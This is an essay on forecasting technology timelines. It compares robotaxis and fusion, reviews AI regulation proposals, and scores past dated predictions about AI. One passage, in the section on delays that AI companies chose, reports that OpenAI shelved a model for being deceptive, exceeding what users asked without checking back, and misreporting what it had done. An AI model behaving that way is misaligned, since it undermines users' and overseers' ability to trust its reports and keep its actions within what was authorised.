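On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw the woman in front of a Cruise car, which hit her too. The car stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. The California DMV's suspension order states that Cruise staff met with the agency the next day and failed to disclose the pull-over, which may have injured her further.

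On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for deployment. It set no end date but gave Cruise a list of steps to get the permits back, and it let the company keep testing with a safety driver, according to GM Authority's *California suspends GM's Cruise driverless operations in San Francisco* (2023). Two days later Cruise stopped running its driverless cars in every other city.

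GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. It blamed increasing competition and the time and money needed to grow the business. Waymo operated under the same two agencies in the same city and kept its permits, so California's rules alone don't explain why Cruise failed. A Cruise car made a bad decision in a rare situation, and the company then concealed that decision from the people whose trust it needed.

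After the suspension, Cruise had no driverless service by the end of October in any of the eight cities that might have counted towards Christiano's bet. Service in all eight depended on one company's reputation, so predicting it was closer to making one forecast than eight.

### Cars without steering wheels

US carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, many of which assume the car has a driver, a steering wheel and pedals. A company whose design doesn't comply can ask NHTSA for an exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year.

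These standards have delayed some vehicles. In July 2024 GM shelved the Origin, a Cruise shuttle with no steering wheel, partly because it didn't know whether regulators would accept the design. Zoox, whose taxi also has no steering wheel, began giving free rides in Las Vegas in September 2025 but needed a further federal exemption to charge fares. It began paid rides eleven months later.

Rules requiring a steering wheel had almost no effect on when driverless rides began, because Waymo puts its equipment in ordinary cars that already have one. The rules also haven't stopped Tesla from building the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel. *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* (Dow, 2026) reports that Lars Moravy, Tesla's head of vehicle engineering, said in October that the company was making many Cybercabs in Texas for its own fleet.

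### Arizona's early permission

Robotaxis arrived late even in Arizona, where the state asked for little, which suggests that permits were not the main cause of the delays. Governor Doug Ducey invited companies to test self-driving cars there in 2015, and an order in March 2018 explicitly allowed cars with nobody inside. Waymo was charging passengers near Phoenix by the end of that year, but with safety drivers. It did not open driverless rides to the public until October 2020, 31 months after the 2018 order.

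Growth was slow after that too. In May 2023 Waymo was giving the public about 10,000 rides a week across all its cities, about a fiftieth of what it gives now. Arizona's government wasn't stopping it from giving more, but Waymo still had to extend its maps and improve its software, and its expensive fleet couldn't yet pay for itself.

Less than three weeks after Ducey's order, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, and Ducey suspended Uber's tests. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. A company that removes the driver also removes the person most likely to be blamed for a crash, so it has to be much surer of its software.

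New York State requires a licensed person in the car even for tests, and in February 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a proposal to allow limited commercial services outside New York City. Waymo already runs a paid service in other large cities, so state law is probably keeping it out of New York. A forecast of when robotaxis will reach every major American city therefore depends on the state's politics as well as on the technology.

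### Fusion's licences came early

In 2023 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses fission reactors, decided to regulate fusion plants under its existing rules for byproduct material rather than as reactors. Those rules cover radioactive substances in places such as hospitals and factories. According to World Nuclear News' *Tennessee issues licence for fusion plant* (2026), the NRC did this because a fusion plant contains no uranium or plutonium and can't produce the self-sustaining chain reaction that defines a fission reactor.

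Licensing a fission plant takes much more paperwork than licensing a fusion machine. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied in March 2008 for a licence to build and run two new reactors and received it almost four years later. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) approach to fusion also lets many states issue the licences. Congress wrote this approach into law in 2024, and the NRC proposed a detailed rule for fusion machines in early 2026.

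Tennessee didn't wait for the final version. World Nuclear News' *Tennessee becomes first US state to set up fusion regulations* (2026) reports that the state's own rules took effect on 9 June 2026, the first in any state. Type One Energy, which plans a 400-megawatt plant there, had applied for a licence in January and held one by the start of September, about eight months later. It hadn't yet broken ground, and it expects the plant to be fully running by 2034, after about eight years of building and testing.

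Nobody has finished building a fusion plant, so no completed plant has had to wait for a licence. Even SPARC, a test machine, was unfinished in August. The closest thing to a regulatory delay came in January 2022, when France's nuclear regulator refused to let ITER's engineers start welding the reactor vessel together until they had answered its questions about misaligned parts and radiation shielding. But ITER was years from operating, and the misaligned parts needed repair anyway.

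The need for permission has played almost no part in fusion's missed dates so far, but rules could still slow fusion later. People who live near a plant may object to tritium, and a serious leak could halt fusion projects, as the dragging of one pedestrian halted Cruise's robotaxis.

### Where AI needs approval

AI needs approval in fields where governments already required it before AI arrived.

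| Use of AI | Approval before use |
|---|---|
| Software that helps diagnose disease | Usually, from a medical regulator |
| A drug that AI designed | Yes, after trials on people |
| Driving a taxi | Depends on the state or country |
| Flying an airliner | Yes, from an aviation regulator |
| Writing software or doing office work | No |
| Mathematics and most computer-based science | No |
| Research on better AI | No |

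These approvals don't keep all AI out. The US Food and Drug Administration has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, many of which help radiologists read scans, though replacing the radiologist is a much bigger step. Aviation is stricter. Engineers must show that flight software does what its written requirements specify and nothing else, which is hard to do for a neural network with billions of learned values.

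Where no regulator has to approve an AI system, its users can still be liable for its mistakes. An accountant who files a tax return written by an AI model is responsible for the errors in it. Liability discourages careless use, but it applies after the harm, so the accountant can start using a new model on the day of its release.

The European Union's AI Act goes further than US law, but it doesn't require a licence for a general-purpose model either. Developers of the largest models, which the law identifies mainly by how much computation their training used, must notify the European Commission, test the models for serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them or order them to withdraw a model. Stricter duties for AI in areas such as hiring and medical devices were due to start in August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay,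 and the European Parliament and member states' governments backed new dates of December 2027 and August 2028.

The United States has no comparable federal law. California requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to get approval. At the White House on 29 September 2026, the leading AI companies signed a voluntary agreement to police themselves. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that there were still no new federal laws two months later. *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) had already described President Trump and Congress as in no hurry to act.

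### Permission to build and permission to use

For forecasters, the most important distinction is between rules that restrict building a technology and rules that restrict using it. California mostly restricted use. Cruise could keep developing its software with safety drivers even after the suspension, so the state delayed the service much more than the engineering. Drug regulators restrict both, because a company needs permission to run the human trials required to finish developing a drug.

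Almost every existing rule on AI concerns its use. A company needs no approval to train a model of any size and use it internally, though it may need local permits for the data centre and its power supply. If a medical regulator took five years to approve an AI doctor, it would delay patients' access by five years but would hardly slow the development of models.

The distinction between developing a system and releasing it is weaker for AI than for cars, because AI companies use their models to build better ones and can do so even with models they can't release. A rule that covers only public releases could leave the companies with models far ahead of anything the public has seen. VandeHei and Allen reported in Axios in November that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic already think their strongest internal models can't safely be released.

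At the end of November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed rules for building AI as well as using it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law covering risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace progress generally. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei still rejects a complete pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

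Under the speed limit, a company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and an agency could extend the wait. Amodei wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to protect itself from competition. According to VandeHei and Allen, he argues that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but the many small companies that adapt models for businesses can't. He has a point about audits. If they cost $50 million a year, a company with sales of $20 billion would pay 0.25% of its revenue, and a start-up with sales of $50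 million would pay all of it.

But the proposals apply to "frontier" companies and models, so the cost to small firms depends on how Congress defines "frontier". The waiting period also doesn't fit the accusation well, because it would restrict whichever company had the strongest new model, which is often Anthropic. It could still help the leading companies if it kept a fast-growing rival from catching up. Safety advocates add that exempting small models is risky, because people can download some of them and remove the safeguards.

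Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to oppose AI regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. A rule that would benefit Anthropic isn't necessarily bad, but the benefit is a good reason for someone else to write the details.

### Delays that AI companies chose

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October, soon after GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and went beyond what people asked it to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It did worse than its predecessor in tests of whether it stayed within its authorised tasks and how it reported what it had done (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). OpenAI released GPT-6.1's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers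 waited about a month longer for a better model.

Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights (the learned values someone would need to copy it) from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

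The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated how much time these measures would gain. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gave a median estimate that the six-week delay would set back dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers keep working during the six weeks. They can use the spare computing power for other experiments, and the training run will include whatever they have learned by the time it starts.

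Waiting periods are more effective because they apply again to every new model.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, Anthropic's experiment | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, Amodei's proposed law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from a model, with wide uncertainty. Lifland assumed that the longer wait began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement, which he calls generous. He wants much stronger measures. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China, since he thinks making superhuman AI safe will take many years. The figure for the training delay is low because the research never stops, though someone with his view might be inclined to find smaller steps inadequate.

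Amodei and Lifland can both be right about the six weeks. A company that falls six weeks behind may lose customers to a rival, even though the date when somebody builds a dangerous model hardly changes.

Even the 60-to-90-day law would change a forecast less than the delays seen in robotaxis and fusion. If a forecaster expects AI to be able to do nearly all white-collar work in two years, a five-month delay gives a slippage ratio of about 1.2. A ratio of 2 would require a two-year delay, and the present proposals don't come close to that unless a regulator uses its power to block training or extends the waiting period many times over.

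## How dated predictions about AI have fared

People have been predicting dates for AI milestones since 1950, so forecasters can use that record as well as analogies with cars and reactors. The founders of the field were far too optimistic, but over the past ten years AI has reached several milestones long before experts expected, which almost never happened with robotaxis or fusion.

### Twelve dated predictions

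The table includes predicted dates that were too late as well as ones that were too early, so some ratios are below 1. A "≥" again marks a lower bound, calculated to 5 December 2026.

| Who and when | Milestone and date | What happened | Slippage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing, mathematician, 1950 | A computer fools 30% of judges in a five-minute typed conversation, in about 50 years | GPT-4 did so in 2023 | 1.5 |
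| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, AI pioneers, 1957 | A computer is world chess champion within ten years | Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 | 3.9 |
| Herbert Simon, 1965 | Machines can do any work a person can within 20 years | They can't yet | ≥3.0 |
| Marvin Minsky, quoted in *Life*, November 1970 | A machine with an average person's general intelligence in three to eight years | No agreed example yet | ≥7.0 on the longest wait |
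| Machine learning researchers, 2016 | AI writes high-grade school essays by 2026 | Chatbots could by early 2023 | 0.7 |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher, 2016 | AI does better than radiologists in five years, perhaps ten | AI helps with many scans, and hospitals still need radiologists | ≥2.0 on five years |
| Emad Mostaque, head of Stability AI, July 2023 | Most of India's outsourced coders gone in a year or two | Indian IT firms still employ millions of people | ≥1.7 |
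| AI researchers, autumn 2023 | AI solves a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in 27 years | AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 | 0.1 |
| Elon Musk, March 2024 | AI smarter than any single person by the end of 2025 | True of some subjects only | ≥1.5 |
| Terence Tao, mathematician, November 2024 | The hardest FrontierMath problems resist AI for several years at least | AI had solved nearly all of the hardest tier by September 2026 | 0.6 or less |
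| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | True of many Anthropic teams by October 2025, by his account | 1.2 at Anthropic, higher elsewhere |
| AI 2027, a scenario, April 2025 | Various figures for 2025 | Progress at about 65% of the predicted pace | 1.5 |

These are famous predictions rather than a fair sample, so their median would mean little.

Turing did best of the early forecasters, but his score depends on what counts as fooling the judges. At a London event in 2014, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy fooled a third of the judges, who could attribute its odd answers to the boy's age and limited English. Counting this as a success would give a ratio of actual to predicted time of 1.3.

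Simon and Newell based their forecasts partly on their own program, which had proved theorems from a logic textbook. Minsky later disputed the words that *Life* attributed to him, but other researchers were nearly as hopeful. Their programs handled small, tidy problems, and progress to large, messy ones took decades.

### Always 20 years away

Human-level AI, like fusion, is jokingly said to be always 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested this against 95 dated predictions made since 1950, reducing each to a single year by taking the midpoint of any range. Of the 62 they classed as expert predictions, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. About 13% would have done so if the predictions had been spread evenly over the next 75 years. Fifteen of the 95 had already failed, and these had put AI about as many years ahead as the others had.

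Only 12 of the 55 predictions tested put AI's arrival within five years of the forecaster's expected death. This counts against the rival theory that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them.

Their best-known conclusion, that experts predict no differently from anyone else, came from a spreadsheet mistake. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, they misread a column that recorded how each person reached a prediction as a record of who was an expert, so Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil were counted as both experts and non-experts.

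When Armstrong sorted the forecasters again, 54% of predictions by people working specifically on AGI were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers, 47% for futurists and 13% for everyone else. The joke fits AGI researchers and futurists much better than it fits other AI researchers.

Public predictions also make a field look more optimistic than it is, because people seldom write books about something they think is far off. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online discussion of AI forecasting, compared surveys with public statements by similar people and found that the dates in the surveys were up to 23 years later than those in the statements. In the early 1970s, around the time *Life* printed Minsky's prediction of three to eight years, the British AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists, and most of them rightly did not expect human-level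 AI by 2014.

### What researchers expected

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Of the 1,634 people contacted, 352 responded. The main question was when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports repeats of the survey in 2022 and 2023. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, about four times as many as in 2022.

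| Survey | Answers to the main question | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% chance that all occupations can be automated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 259 | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 461 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

The expected date for advanced AI has moved closer, whereas fusion's receded for decades. In surveys, the wait for a 50% chance fell from 45 years in 2016 to 24 in 2023, or three years per calendar year. At that rate it would reach zero in 2031, and the 2023 forecast would have a ratio of actual to predicted wait of about 0.3, compared with the 2.3 and 4 implied by the fusion forecasts. But two-thirds of the fall came between the last two surveys, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared, so it is hardly a steady trend. The date has also moved later at times. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) resurveyed the 2016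 respondents three years later and found that their date had slipped from 2062 to 2076.

The overall date may partly reflect researchers' general mood. Between 2022 and 2023 it moved 13 years earlier, but the dates for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later.

The wording of the question affects these forecasts at least as much as news does, so people can quote very different dates as "what AI researchers expect". In 2023, respondents who were asked for the year by which they saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence put it 17 years away, while those who were asked for its chance by certain years put it 34 years away. The date was 2047 when the question was about all tasks and 2116 when it was about all occupations, although the two events are nearly the same.

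Specific milestones are easier to check. The 2016 respondents expected AI to translate languages by 2024, write high-school essays by 2026 and drive lorries by 2027. GPT-4 could translate well and write good essays by March 2023, so translation came about a year early and essays about three. Driverless lorries carry freight on only a few routes, a year before the predicted date. The respondents' dates for retail work (2031), a bestselling book (2049) and surgery (2053) have not yet passed. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the predicted date for an AI-written bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034 in three years.

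The largest misses were in mathematics. The 2023 respondents thought AI would need 22 years to routinely prove theorems at the standard of the top journals, and 27 to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists a proof of one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, among several major results that AI helped produce within ten days in November.

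The proof may not meet the survey's wording, which specified a solution "without more input from humans". According to VentureBeat, people still set the agenda and supply the first strategies. Even if AI took until the end of 2030 to solve such a problem alone, the ratio would be under 0.3. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis to illustrate how hard it is to forecast an insight, and they took its age as a hint that nobody was about to solve it.

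The 2023 respondents also named jobs they expected to be among the last that machines could take over. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers.

### A forecasting tournament

Expertise in AI may not make researchers good at forecasting. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people, some of them experts and others "superforecasters", who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers, including four about AI tests.

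| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying each column would give a probability for all four of about 0.2% for the experts and 0.003% for the superforecasters, a ratio of roughly 65 to one in the experts' favour. But the four questions weren't independent, so the evidence for the experts is much weaker than that. On all the questions together, the two groups were about equally accurate.

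The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. For 2024, the superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

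Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly, and the rule didn't rely on anyone's opinion of what AI could do.

The olympiad sets school pupils problems with known solutions. A harder question in 2022 would have been whether AI could solve problems that experts couldn't, and AI has since done that too. But one AI question from the tournament, whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, still has four years to run. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

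### Benchmarks

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

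Tao had seen some of the hardest problems in the original set before Tier 4 existed. He thought AI would take at least several years to solve them, but it took less than two. Benchmark scores often rise slowly, then quickly, then level off near the top, so a benchmark can go from a 5% score to saturation in about a year.

People who already expected rapid progress have overestimated its pace. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real faults in open-source software. AI 2027 predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Respondents to a forecasting survey expected 88% by the end of 2025, and the best score was 81%.

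Since 2018, the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has published about ten predictions a year for the following twelve months. It has graded 69, of which 33 came true, 13 partly did and 23 did not. The predictions carry no probabilities, so their calibration can't be measured, though the record would be well calibrated if each had been given about an even chance.

### Radiologists and programmers

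At a 2016 conference in Toronto, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was completely obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though it might take ten. Ten years have now passed. In 2025 he told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only reading images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

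Besides reading images, radiologists advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for the diagnosis. The United States takes on more than a thousand new radiology trainees a year, and they train for about five years. If hospitals had followed Hinton's advice and taken on none since 2017, the country would now have over 5,000 fewer radiologists.

Mostaque wrongly predicted in July 2023 that most outsourced coders in India would be gone within a year or two. Amodei's 2025 prediction was narrower and did better. He expected AI to write 90% of code within six months and nearly all of it within a year. By October 2025 he said the 90% prediction was true of many teams at Anthropic, but it was far from true of the software industry.

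Even if AI writes 90% of the code, companies don't need 90% fewer programmers, because people still decide what to build and check the result. Amodei made a separate forecast about jobs in May 2025, when he said AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. Nobody can fully score that forecast until 2030.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

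In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence, or ability far beyond that of humans, during 2027. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a good forecasting record. In 2021 he wrote a blog post forecasting the years up to 2026, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judged that a reader who didn't notice its date could mistake it for a slightly garbled history.

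AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on measurable predictions, averaged across categories, had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a slippage ratio of about 1.5. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75%, or a ratio of 1.3, but the group prefers the category average because seven of the 15 concern computing power.

The forecasters graded their own work, and some of the grades depended on which version of the forecast they used. METR's 80% time horizon grew slightly faster than the forecasters' model had implied, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in a graph they had published, which contained an error.

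Revenue and valuation were harder to predict than the overall figure suggests. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late. In a discussion of an outside grading on the blog Second Thoughts, a member of the group said revenue had since moved further ahead of the prediction.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved in three months from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company with an automated coder would, by definition, rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates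 slightly earlier again. It conceded that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough.

Then in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research to conclude, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that the speed-up was five months ahead of AI 2027. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the probability of such a large speed-up by November at under 4%. Within a year, AI 2027 had therefore gone from being judged about 50% too fast to being judged too slow. The two verdicts are not directly comparable, because the first covers many measures and the second rests on a single estimate for one company.

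### AGI dates still open

| Who and when | What has to happen | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind, November 2026 | "Minimal AGI", able to do the kinds of thinking that people typically can | 65% before 2028 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Probably in 2027 |
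| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Dario Amodei, January 2025 | AI better than almost all people at almost all tasks | January 2027 to January 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind, October 2026 | A system with the full range of human cognitive abilities | October 2028 to October 2029 |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 9% by 2030 |
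| Dario Amodei, September 2026 | AI could cure most major diseases | 2031 to 2036 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 |

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave a date by which AI "could" cure diseases. He gave no probability, so this forecast will be hard to score. Legg's 65% probability is provisional, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). He has named dates around 2028 since at least 2011, so his forecast is still on schedule.

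Hassabis has moved his predicted dates for AGI much closer. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), a Chinese technology article, reports that he had long put AGI at least five to ten years away. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reports that he said three to five years in June 2026 and two to three in October. The midpoint of his range therefore moved about 14 months earlier, from June 2030 to April 2029.

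In *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, Kanchwala quotes Hassabis as saying "I'm updating nearer and nearer." If Hassabis can tell that his next revision will also bring the date closer, he should make it now, because a well-calibrated forecaster can't predict the direction of the next change.

Musk's predicted date for AI smarter than any person has stayed a year or two away. In March 2024 he expected it by the end of 2025, and in January 2026 he expected it by the end of that year, or 2027 at the latest.

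The definition of AGI is also changing. Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein Test" for it, but accounts of the test differ. Kanchwala says an AI trained only on knowledge up to 1911 has to derive general relativity. 程 gives the cut-off as 1901 and says the AI has to reproduce Einstein's 1905 papers, including special relativity. Either version would require training a model only on texts from before the cut-off, so AGI could arrive by Hassabis's definition before anyone has run the test.

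Other people say AGI is already here. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) examines statements made after the release of GPT-6 Astra in September. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that AGI had arrived, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he personally thought "we're there". Neither defined AGI or gave a test for it.

The society compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed, but even the results of a single test were open to dispute. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the meaning of "AGI" has slipped since the term was confined to technical papers. A company that announces AGI without defining it can say it met its date, much as Tesla could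 say it launched a robotaxi service on time.

### Capability forecasts and deployment forecasts

Many of the forecasts that have missed since 2016 either underestimated how fast AI would gain abilities or overestimated how fast it would take over people's jobs. Survey respondents underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, and tournament participants underestimated its progress on all four AI tests. Hinton and Mostaque expected whole occupations to shrink much sooner than they have. The tournament participants made both kinds of mistake, because they also overestimated climate technologies, which needed factories and buyers as well as working science.

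The clearest counterexample is the chess prediction by Simon and Newell, two of AI's founders, which was purely about capability and about 30 years too early. The pattern therefore depends on the period, and a forecaster in 1975 would have learned the opposite lesson from the record. Some more recent capability forecasts have also been too early, including the two for SWE-bench Verified and Musk's for AI smarter than any person. People who expected rapid progress made all of these forecasts, while the researchers and superforecasters who expected too little were more cautious to begin with.

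Revenue is a counterexample on the deployment side, since companies earn it only when people use AI. Forecasters in the survey that overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Annualized revenue from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from over $500 million in September 2025 to more than $2.5 billion by April 2026.

Forecasters have overestimated revenue too. *situational awareness a two year scorecard* grades a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, whose rough projection put AI revenue at an annual rate of about $100 billion. The highest estimate in March 2026 was about $60 billion.

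Claude Code spread quickly because a programmer can start using it in an afternoon, without the employer reorganising any work. Replacing a radiologist requires changes to hospitals, insurance and the law. Forecasters have therefore predicted the replacement of whole occupations much too early, but they have not consistently made this mistake with tools that people can adopt by themselves.

Since 2022, cautious forecasters of AI capabilities have been furthest off on problems with checkable answers, such as olympiad questions and proofs. The 2023 researchers may still prove right about work that is harder to check. They expected AI to need 19 years to carry out a study and write a paper good enough for a leading machine learning conference, and reviewers still reject papers by AI agents.

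Some unresolved AGI predictions mix capability with deployment. For example, the AI Futures Project defines its AI researcher by what a company would prefer to do with its staff, and outsiders can't observe that preference unless the company acts on it.

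## How far the two records should move an AI forecast

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster uses as a guide to a new one. According to *Reference class forecasting*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, the forecaster collects similar past projects, finds the distribution of their costs or completion times, and compares the new project with it. Suppose a builder promises a new kitchen in six weeks. If 40 neighbours have had similar kitchens fitted and half waited more than ten weeks, ten weeks is a better first estimate than six.

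Robotaxis and fusion are only two cases, and neither is much like AI. Daniel Kokotajlo would call the comparison an analogy, which he describes in *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021) as a reference class with lower standards, because it can rest on few cases and weak similarities. He thinks analogies are useful, but that people often trust them too much, as if they were proper reference classes.

### Technologies picked because they were late

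Robotaxis and fusion are also a flawed reference class because people chose them for being late. Any list of "perpetually imminent" technologies leaves out the ones that arrived when forecasters expected.

In an invented example, companies promise 100 technologies, each in five years. Sixty arrive on time, 30 take ten years and ten take 20, so the average slippage ratio is 1.6. If companies keep making such promises at a steady rate, a journalist who lists the overdue technologies on any given day will find too many of the slowest ones, because they stay overdue for 15 years and the ten-year ones for only five. Half the list will come from the slowest tenth, so the journalist will conclude that technologies take three times as long as promised, on average, rather than 1.6 times.

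Herbert Simon expected machines to do all human work by 1985, so people who doubt AI dates can answer that AGI is overdue too. That would make the overdue list the right comparison for Simon's forecast. But current forecasts of dates around 2028 rest on different evidence, and their deadlines haven't passed. Simon's failure counts against them only as far as they share his reasoning.

### Solar power against official forecasts

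Solar power grew faster than most official forecasts predicted. In 2010 the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, projected 294 gigawatts of solar capacity by 2030, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Solar Power*. The world had about 305 gigawatts by the end of 2016, according to Business Insider's *One chart shows how solar energy growth is skyrocketing compared to predictions*. Reaching the projected level took about six years instead of 20, a slippage ratio of about 0.3. By the end of 2025 the total was around 2,800 gigawatts, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026*.

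Creutzig (2017), in *Why solar keeps being underestimated*, reports that the IEA had predicted growth of 16 to 32% a year for 1998 to 2010, while actual growth averaged 38%. Over ten years, 19% annual growth multiplies capacity by 5.7 and 38% multiplies it by 25. Greenpeace, which wanted solar to succeed, also underestimated its growth. Creutzig blames energy models for giving too little weight to generous subsidies, buyers' willingness to pay extra for green power, and how quickly costs fall as factories make more panels.

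Forecasters also underestimated how fast solar power would get cheaper. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections of the yearly fall in the cost of solar systems between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% and none reached 6%, but the actual fall was 15% a year. Systems became 80% cheaper over the decade, compared with the 23% implied by the average projection.

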